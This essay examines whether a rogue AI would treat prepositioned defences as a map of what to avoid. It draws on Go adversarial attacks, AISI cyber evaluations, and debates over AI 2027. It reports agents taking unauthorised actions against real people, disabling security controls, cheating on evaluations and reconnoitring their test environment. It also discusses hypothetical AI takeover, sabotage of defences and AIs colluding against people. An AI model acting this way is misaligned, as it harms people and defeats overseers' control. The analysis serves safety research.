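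The deception still worked on testers who had been told it was possible. In the table, the group that faced decoys and had been warned did worst. The only tester who correctly identified any decoys had heard the warning, but also mistook several real machines for decoys and complained that the warning "really screwed with my head".

There is weaker evidence that the warning made the decoys work better. Warned testers hit their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for the others, and fewer of them tried to log on to one. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the earlier hits as eager hunting for the deception and the fewer logon attempts as slower progress, but some warned testers may have become better at leaving decoys alone. The researchers also made many comparisons and left out most of those that showed no significant difference, which makes the results look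 more consistent than they may have been.

Warning testers about decoys had little effect when there were none. Some of these testers blamed their failures on deception, and one complained of spending most of the day going down "rabbit holes", but as a group they did not do significantly worse than those who had heard no warning. The researchers suspect that the simulated network had too few of the faults that an intruder might mistake for traps on a real one.

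Real intruders would have more time than the testers had. Over half the testers said a job like this normally takes them a week or more, and patient intruders might learn to spot such simple decoys. They would also have more to lose from an alarm.

### What secrecy costs the defender

A secret defence can leak, and its owner may go on relying on it without knowing that it has. In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at following Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret so that the Soviets would not make their submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and Green and Long report that the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. Secret methods of attack can leak in the same way. EternalBlue was secret until a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017, and ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* reports that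 ransomware using it infected 240,000 machines on its first day.

Secrecy also stops friendly critics from examining a defence. In Swire's story of the pit, trespassers start to test the ground with long sticks, so the householder covers the pit with something that will bear a stick but not a man. Each attempt teaches both sides something. The owner of a secret defence misses these lessons unless he arranges his own tests. Green and Long point out that even in classified war games, many players do not have access to all the relevant secret programmes. At best, they have to trust that the weapons, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

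Owners may also keep too much secret. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for the public, and that government agencies do the same because they face no test in the market. In posts collected as *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, Schneier discusses the Department of Homeland Security's request to keep reports of network failures secret, for fear that they would give terrorists a "virtual road map". He thinks secrecy creates a false sense of security more often than it creates actual security.

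### When nothing can move

The guard in the storeroom example does so well because he can move to a different place each day. A concrete fort or a ditch stays where it is. Its builder can make a random choice once, such as where to lay the mines or which camera boxes to leave empty, but every attack then reveals a little of that choice. If attackers can observe the defence for years and share what they find, they may eventually learn the whole layout. An AI system might know much of it from the start, if its training data included published descriptions of the defence.

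The owner of a fixed defence can add parts that can be moved. Under Carter's plan, trucks would have moved missiles among fixed shelters, and a network administrator can change a decoy's address in minutes. The owner can also delay choosing where to place obstacles, as Estonia does by keeping its dragon's teeth in storage. An owner who can do neither should assume that the attacker knows the layout and ask whether the defence would still be worth having.

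Swire's reasoning leaves one case in which a hidden trap that cannot move may still be worth building, which is when the first attack is likely to be decisive. The attacker then has no earlier attempts to learn from, and the secret only has to last until that attack. But the defender would be relying heavily on a device that had never been tested against a real opponent.

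## Do present AI systems find ways round fixed defences?

AI systems have got round fixed defences in several tests, mostly when they had unlimited attempts and nobody was trying to stop them. They did much worse when software rules or other AI systems obstructed them. Hardly any of these tests required a system to study a defence and plan a long campaign to get round it, so the results are better evidence of persistent searching than of strategy.

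### Go programs trained against known attacks

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. Yet by the end of 2022 researchers had trained an attacker that beat one of the strongest, KataGo, in 97 per cent of games. The attacker uses the *cyclic attack*: it lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can beat the attacker, and people easily learn to defend against the trick.

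Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second took nine rounds. In each, the program learned to beat the latest attacker, which then learned to beat the improved program. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the blind spot.

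The researchers then froze each defended program and trained new attackers against it. An attacker could find out what move the program would make in any position, but could not see its internal workings.

| Defence | Old attacker's wins | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – |
| Practice from hand-picked positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds against trained attackers | a few per cent | 90% |
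| Different neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a human, but the programs had learned to stop particular rings without learning how to stop rings in general. One attacker won 91 per cent of games with a new method, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

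The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because the results depend on how many positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is already better than any human when it examines 64. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions, but in only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The attacker listed at 90 per cent in the table still won 42 per cent of games when the program examined 65,536 positions. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language summary of the work, adds that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo, so the defences still had some value.

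The new attacks still needed only a fraction of the computing that had gone into the defended program, 8 per cent against the first defence and 26 per cent against the second. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the balance favours attackers, but they also report that in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Both figures can be right only if the 26 per cent compares the attacker with all of the program's training, including learning to play Go in the first place. Once a defender has a trained program, each new attack takes much more computing to find than to block.

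The defended programs could not change while the new attackers trained. A program that kept learning might do better, and Tseng and colleagues propose testing that. Its owner would have to notice each new attack first, and the program would probably lose some games before then.

The attackers in this study improved by trial and error, not by reasoning about the defence. They played a huge number of games against an exact copy of it, and losing a game did them no harm.

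### A company network with nobody guarding it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models as *agents*, which use software tools and decide for themselves what to do next. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine stages, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

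| Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American model | August 2026 | 7 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April results, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives those for May. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The August figures come from CAISI (2026), a joint assessment published by AISI's American counterpart. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 17.

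None of these tests had active defenders. The networks also lacked the kind of security software most companies run, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers had deliberately included a route to the database, so there was always one to find. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

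A little arithmetic suggests how much an alert defender might change. Suppose an agent completes the attack 70 per cent of the time, and a defender now has a 5 per cent chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of success falls to

0.7 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.14.

This assumes the agent would behave as it did before, and a more careful agent would do better. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. At that rate, an intruder who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once, if nobody notices the failures.

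In May AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests. By late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no post announcing results from a network with active defenders.

### Blocked commands and AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, first ran an AI attacker on undefended practice networks, where it reached between 41 and 100 per cent of its targets. They then added AI defenders, which closed weaknesses and watched for intruders while the attacker worked. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker's success fell from 100 per cent to zero under the best arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. The defender was less successful on a company network, where the attacker advanced at a third of its former speed and took about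 45 per cent fewer machines.

In another test, a smaller model defended the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. As at Capita, early detection did not stop the attacker, which took 11 of 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but some of the researchers work for a company that makes the smaller model and others for one that supplies practice networks. In one setup the defender had full control of every machine from the start, which few security teams have in practice. The defenders also spent their first minutes closing weaknesses, so part of their success came from building a better static defence, and it is hard to tell how much their reactions to the attacker added.

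Fixed controls can also work without a defender. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents that had already broken into a system could keep their access to it. With the system's own security controls switched on, the agents succeeded on 5.5 to 13.3 per cent of 128 tasks, with three attempts at each. This was 13 to 30 percentage points lower than without the controls. The agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes instead of trying another method.

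This is the most direct evidence that present agents are not good at getting round obstacles, since an attacker that keeps retrying a blocked route is not adapting much. But the agents sometimes succeeded, and in some of those cases they disabled the control meant to stop them.

Newer models do better on long tasks. The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time in multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. However, it scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 for Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If those results are typical, present models are improving faster at finding a way in than at avoiding notice.

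### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reported incidents in 2026 in which agents under test reached outside systems without permission.

AISI had left the internet open to its agents and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not have to defeat a barrier to get out. AISI says they were trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its incident, though it bases this on tests it ran afterwards. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents look for routes their operators did not intend, but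 they provide little evidence that agents can defeat a defence they know about.

The actions AISI found show some signs of planning. Most were part of a sustained effort by one agent, which changed its approach when a person objected. The effort failed because a human reviewer refused to cooperate. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Behaviour like this seems to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. These attempts were meant to finish the user's task, not to serve a goal of the model's own. The figure covers only attempts the monitoring caught. Shortcuts are more common in tests, and AISI says it found cheating in all of its evaluations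 of models' hacking ability.

### Finding the route first

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for weaknesses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes how AISI did this with its own research platform. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, and one found a five-step route through the platform for under £150. The whole project cost less than £1,000.

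At that price, an owner can repeat the search whenever he changes the system, which helps because a map of attack routes soon goes out of date. He can also close a route as soon as he finds it. But an intruder can buy a similar search, and finding a weakness does not fix it, as Capita discovered.

The exercise also gave reason to doubt that real defenders would be alert. AISI had copied its usual alarms into the test system, and one basic commercial alarm flagged nothing the agents did.

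### Searching and planning

There is strong evidence that AI systems can search for an open route when each attempt takes little effort. The Go attackers found a route past every defence, and agents on AISI's network often got through 32 steps without human guidance. The evidence is weaker for cases where something blocks the agent, since the agents in *CyberPersistBench* often failed to look for another way.

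Long-term planning is harder to see in these results. An agent that completes a 20-hour attack has to remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes, which takes some planning. But it can also get far by trying whatever is in reach and moving on when something works. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when a model stalls, its progress alone doesn't show whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

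Agents can learn a good deal about their surroundings, which is the first thing they would need to do to plan a way round a defence. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an agent in a sealed test environment and taken some precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

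That is reconnaissance. The Egyptians did years of it before they crossed the Suez Canal, but they also built a plan around what they learned. To test whether an AI system would do anything similar, researchers would have to show it a defence well in advance, give it several targets to choose from, penalise it for every alarm it set off and let it wait before attacking. None of the tests above did all of this.

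## Would a planning rogue AI treat prepositioned defences as a map of what to avoid?

People who expect a rogue AI to study defences and plan its attack around them rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The AI can learn what the defences are.
2. At least one route outside them would be enough for it to win.
3. That route costs the AI less than breaking through the defences or disabling them.
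4. The defender will not close the route in time.

If all four premises are true, air filters and hardened computers mostly show the AI where not to attack. But someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and thinks they are independent, should be only 66 per cent sure that all four are true. The premises are easier to judge when applied to a particular proposal, and Vitalik Buterin's drew replies from several people who accept most of them.

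### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In its worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and wrongly trusts it. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 is covering the prairies with factories. It releases a dozen diseases that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors.

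Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but thinks the killing would be much harder. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that instant tests could cut it threefold by telling people to isolate, and that a mild boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

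4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

He estimates a 10- to 20-fold cut in transmission and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so the disease would still spread after a tenfold cut. The three factors also multiply only if each measure works everywhere. Someone who isolates at home can still infect his family, and the filters at his office don't protect them.

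Buterin also expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because developers can run the best bug-finding AI on their own code before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI advisers to check what a highly persuasive AI tells them. He thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key programmers had these advisers.

He hopes that an AI which already holds a powerful position won't risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part, though he doesn't claim that people would come through such a war well. He also names three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the local forces that provide physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

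### Can the AI learn what the defences are?

An AI would almost certainly learn about filters and lamps in millions of buildings. In *AI 2027*, it might have designed them, because the leading companies' AIs develop almost all the new technology of 2028 and 2029, as Kokotajlo explains.

An attacker will find it much harder to predict how well a defence will work. Soviet planners in 1980 knew where every American silo was, but not whether 100 missiles would survive an attack or 500. An AI planning a pandemic would have to guess how many people would isolate and how fast laboratories would respond, and it couldn't rehearse the attack.

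A rogue AI might also attack before it had studied the defences much. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, describe a "blitz" by an AI that may be better than any human at hacking and at least roughly our equal at long-term planning, but lacks deep strategic foresight. It might expect its developers to replace it within months and so prefer a small chance of victory to none, or it might overrate its chances. Defences already in place would be very useful against such an AI. The idea that a rogue AI would study defences and plan around them fits a patient AI better.

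### Is there always another route?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks Buterin is wrong to examine particular weapons. In his comment on Kokotajlo's post, he says a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can name, so refuting the named plans proves little. Kokotajlo grants that a friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if it prepared carefully, but he still expects the defenders to lose because a more powerful AI could think of another strategy or sabotage their countermeasures.

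Demski's point is a good reason to expect surprises, but a surprising method can still fail. The Belgians at Eben-Emael did not foresee gliders or hollow charges, yet alert crews in two machine-gun bunkers might have stopped the attack. The argument also doesn't establish how many unknown routes exist or how much they have in common.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) argues more concretely that a dangerous AI could gain control by many routes. Suppose developers keep the AI on a sealed computer. A perfect seal would stop it from tricking a guard and escaping, but wouldn't stop someone from letting it out. A company might do so to keep up with competitors, a researcher because he wrongly thought it was safe, or a government because it was losing a war. Even an AI that stayed sealed could end up in control if people got used to following its advice.

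*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk "disjunctive" when any one of several conditions would cause the disaster, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. A "conjunctive" risk needs several conditions together, so it is at most as likely as the least likely of them. AI takeover may well be both, with many possible weapons that all share a few requirements.

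Michael Vermeer's team at RAND found this pattern when it asked whether an AI could kill every human. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if the AI fired all 12,000 or so. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would have to reach the communities that shut themselves off. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if the AI could produce them without anyone stopping it.

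Vermeer's team concluded that, whichever weapon it chose, the AI would have to adopt human extinction as an aim, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Blocking any one of these four would make it fail.

The finding applies less well to takeover. An AI that ruled people could still rely on them, and it could take its time over everything else. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. Air filters would not prevent that, but people would have to build the machines that ran all those AIs, and they could notice the numbers growing and stop building.

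### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin turn the second premise into what they call the "single domain theorem": the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover. They use it to warn about the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes but the next layer covers most of them. Extra layers do not help if an attacker can go round all of them.

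The theorem is true by definition, since takeover follows if a domain is undefended and winning there is enough. The dispute is over whether any such domain exists, and Barten and Martin say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in one domain to win through that domain alone.

Their own example spans more than one domain. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. A defender could stop this at the escape, the persuasion or the weapon. If each barrier independently stopped half the attempts that reached it, one attempt in eight would get through. Even then, the threat would work only if governments gave in instead of destroying the computer.

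A disease that killed almost everyone would be a better candidate. Barten and Martin rate biology as the domain where attackers have the greatest advantage today, though they call their ratings speculative. But somebody would have to make and spread the disease, and Vermeer's isolated communities would still be there afterwards.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

People often support the avoidance argument with an idea that was originally about an AI's own goals. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, and after the programmers penalise a list of drugs, it starts looking for a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin. Each time, the AI finds the option most like the forbidden one that the wording of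 the ban doesn't cover.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a simpler example, a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one. A reader's comment adds a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, Eurisko found nearby strategies that the new rules still allowed.

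According to Arbital, the problem arises when an AI searches for anything that serves its goal and has too many options for the programmers to check. In noughts and crosses, which has only nine squares, the programmers could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square worked the same way.

A rogue AI planning an attack would also have a huge number of options, but if a physical defence blocks one, the next best may be much worse. A ban on heroin leaves its close substitutes available. But an air filter stops most of the close substitutes for an airborne virus as well as the virus itself, so the AI might have to switch to something quite different, such as poisoned water or drones. The attacker's ability to switch is therefore a stronger objection to narrow defences than to broad ones.

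Arbital's remedy is to give the AI a list of approved strategies instead of forbidden ones. Network administrators can do something similar by blocking every unapproved connection, but there is no practical equivalent for a city's air and water.

### Is the other route cheaper?

Buterin admits that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. But he thinks neither could give the AI the sudden, clean victory it wins in the story. If filters and tests forced Consensus-1 to use drones, it would lose secrecy, and people could start fighting back on the first day. The routes that the defences leave open may therefore be far harder for an attacker than the one they close.

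Kokotajlo partly agrees. He suspects real events would be messier than *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues had to keep short, but he thinks people would still lose. By then Consensus-1 would have a huge force of robots and drones built in America and China, and it could conquer France even if no AI could hack the French power grid. An attacker that strong can take a route that uses up a lot of its resources. The same defences would use up a much larger share of a weaker AI's resources, so they are most useful before the AI controls factories and armies.

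The law also restricts the defender more than the attacker. As Barten and Martin point out, a rogue AI can steal money, break into servers and copy itself freely, while an AI that defends people has to obey the law. The defending AI may have public trust, lawful funds and help from the authorities, but it may have to wait until the rogue AI commits a crime before acting.

Disabling a defence may sometimes be easier than avoiding it. Kokotajlo expects that OpenBrain's AI would loudly fund many defensive projects and neglect the few that could stop it. Another commenter suggests that it might make people who prepare for disasters look ridiculous, or sell filters that stop every virus except one. The AI would then be using its map of defences to choose what to sabotage. That is worse for the defenders, who would be relying on protection that did not work. But sabotage is easier to detect than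 avoidance, which leaves no evidence, because any competent laboratory could test a suspicious filter.

### Can the defender close the route in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, doubts that defences usually come first. In the same discussion he asks why, before chatbots began encouraging delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He adds that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in fast defences.

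Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI six months behind a rogue one would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thinks a six-month lead matters little when both a takeover and the physical defences against it would take years.

The value of a lead depends on how AI progresses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If ability doubles every six months, an AI six months ahead is always twice as able as its rival. But progress might keep speeding up. Suppose an AI's ability is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the time left before it makes some great breakthrough. A rival six months behind has six months longer to go, so the leader's advantage is

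(*T* + 6 months)/*T*.

This is 1.25 at two years before the breakthrough, 2 at six months and about 6 at five weeks. Davidson's view is much easier to accept if progress is steady, and Kokotajlo's if it is not.

They also disagree about whether people could trust the leading AI's help. Davidson suggests that OpenBrain's staff ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get a separate list from human experts. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had included, the staff would have reason to suspect it of holding back and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replies that outsiders can already list reforms OpenAI ought to make to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and nobody treats the ones it hasn't made as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answers that a whole company testing its own AI has more influence over it than a few campaigners have over OpenAI.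 Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had been imagining company leaders who already trusted the AI.

Davidson's test would be cheap, and companies could start using it now. But it catches only omissions that human experts can recognise, so a superintelligence could hold back an idea that nobody else had thought of.

Rival AIs might watch each other, but Finnveden thinks that if all the most powerful ones were disloyal, they would probably cooperate against people and share what they gained. Davidson replies that people can offer any one of them a reward, backed by courts and contracts, for informing on the others, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to believe each other's promises. Finnveden still thinks people would probably fail to make a good enough offer, even if one would save them, and Davidson concedes that they might well fail.

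In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic about this defence even if some powerful AIs are friendly. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most kinds of mental work. According to an abstract of the essay, good AGIs might fail because attacking is easier than defending, because people don't trust them enough to let them act, or because they lack resources. Byrnes thinks better computer security and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough. The remaining options are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or handing the defence to a friendly AGI that people can no longer correct.

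These arguments count more heavily against defences that somebody still has to build. If a filter is already running and nobody has sabotaged it, defenders have to race the AI only to block the routes that remain open.

### What is a map worth?

Suppose there are five routes to takeover. Each is blocked with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the AI can make only one attempt. If it cannot tell which routes are open, it picks one and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If it knows, it fails only when all five are blocked, so its chance of success is

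1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

The map makes the AI about four times as likely to succeed. An AI without a map would do equally well if it could try all five routes, so an attacker that can fail without penalty, like those that beat the Go programs, hardly needs one. To limit an AI with a perfect map to a 10 per cent chance of success, the defender would have to block each route with a probability of about 98 per cent.

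| What the AI knows | How the routes are arranged | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | five independent routes | 10% |
| Whether each route is open, but wrong one time in five | five independent routes | 25% |
| Everything | five independent routes | 41% |
| Everything | twenty independent routes | 88% |
| Everything | five routes that are all open or all blocked together | 10% |
| Everything | five routes, never more than one open | 50% |
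| Everything | five independent routes that also share a step, blocked 90% of the time | 4% |

A map that is wrong one time in five is much less useful than it seems. When it shows a route as open, the route is actually open only 31 per cent of the time, because far more routes are blocked than open. An AI that expected its developers to delete it after a failed attack might not take that risk.

If the five routes always open and close together, the map is useless because no route is better than another. The AI's chance of getting through is then only 10 per cent, provided each route is still blocked 90 per cent of the time. In practice, a shared weakness usually adds to the danger. Suppose all five defences run on the same software, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that opens every route at once. If they otherwise fail independently, the AI's chance of having an open route rises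 from 41 to 53 per cent. An AI that can plant the flaw itself may not have to rely on chance.

The 50 per cent row could describe a defender who is one mobile reserve short and leaves somewhere uncovered whenever he moves one. The openings never overlap, so each adds its full 10 per cent to an informed attacker's chance of success.

The defender gains most from blocking a step that every route needs. If that step is blocked 90 per cent of the time, the AI's chance of success cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many routes it finds. But if just one of the five routes avoids the step, the AI's chance rises from 4 to 13 per cent.

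The table also leaves out waiting. An AI with a perfect map will find all routes blocked at once 59 per cent of the time, and it can then do nothing until one opens. If breakdowns and repairs make each year's working defences independent of the previous year's, an AI that watches for five years has a 93 per cent chance of finding an open route. The defender may find the AI during those years, and improving the defences overall would lower its chances. But moving defences around without improving them can help an attacker who has time to watch.

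### Defences that do not depend on naming the threat

Buterin's comparison of two tests shows the difference between narrow and broad defences. A PCR test, the standard laboratory test for Covid, copies genetic sequences that scientists already know, so it misses an entirely new virus. Rapid sequencing can also read unfamiliar genetic material. An AI needs only to design a new virus to avoid the PCR test, but it has to find places without sensors or give up on viruses to avoid sequencing.

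Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, model a similar choice, between strengthening individual targets and protecting many at once. They include natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. Natural disasters do not seek out the least protected targets, so a broad defence that also protects against them has some benefits that do not depend on what the AI does.

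| Measure | How an AI could avoid it | What people still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for one disease | use another disease | protection from that disease |
| PCR tests for known viruses | design a new virus | faster diagnosis of the known ones |
| Air filters and germ-killing lamps | use water, insects or drones | less flu, and the AI loses a quiet weapon |
| Sequencing of unknown viruses | use a weapon without genetic material | early warning of natural outbreaks |
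| Fewer nuclear warheads | use another weapon | a less destructive war if people start one |
| Emergency food and manual control of power and water | hunt down the survivors | help after almost any disaster |

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, and thinks these measures would help whether or not AI caused a catastrophe. Dismantling a warhead also has an advantage over guarding it, because an AI might get past the guards.

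Broad defences still have limits. Filters in every building would not stop a drone, and they cost much more than a vaccine stockpile because they have to be nearly everywhere. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin, thinks such measures could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans far better than people. He expects them to improve safety for months or years. That could be valuable if people used the time to make the most powerful AIs trustworthy, which is Kokotajlo's priority. He compares such defences to giving everyone body armour to prevent murder, when societies actually rely on police to catch murderers.

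### What evidence would favour each side?

The most direct test would be to give a skilled team, with the best AI available, a full description of a set of defences and ask it to find a way round them on paper or in a simulation. The defenders would then close that route and the team would try again. The avoidance argument would look much stronger if the tenth route took no more effort than the first and was just as hard to detect. If the routes instead became longer and easier to detect, and kept passing through the same few steps, defenders would have good reason to keep building.

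The gap between companies is easier to track. Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was improving fastest, and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubts this will happen, because he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months. A company that did that work and stayed within three months of the frontier would be evidence against that expectation.

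Researchers could also give several different AIs a chance to conspire in a simulation and offer each a reward for reporting the others. It would support Davidson if the AIs usually reported the plot, and Finnveden if they usually kept quiet. Demski could reply that a superintelligence might behave differently from any system people can test.

Kokotajlo has asked Buterin and Davidson each to write a version of *AI 2027* in which the defences hold. He predicts that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the AI advisers, since nobody would have the skill until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining the builders. To make the story convincing, its writer would have to say who built each defence and when. People could check those claims as the years went by, though even a convincing story would not prove that defences work.
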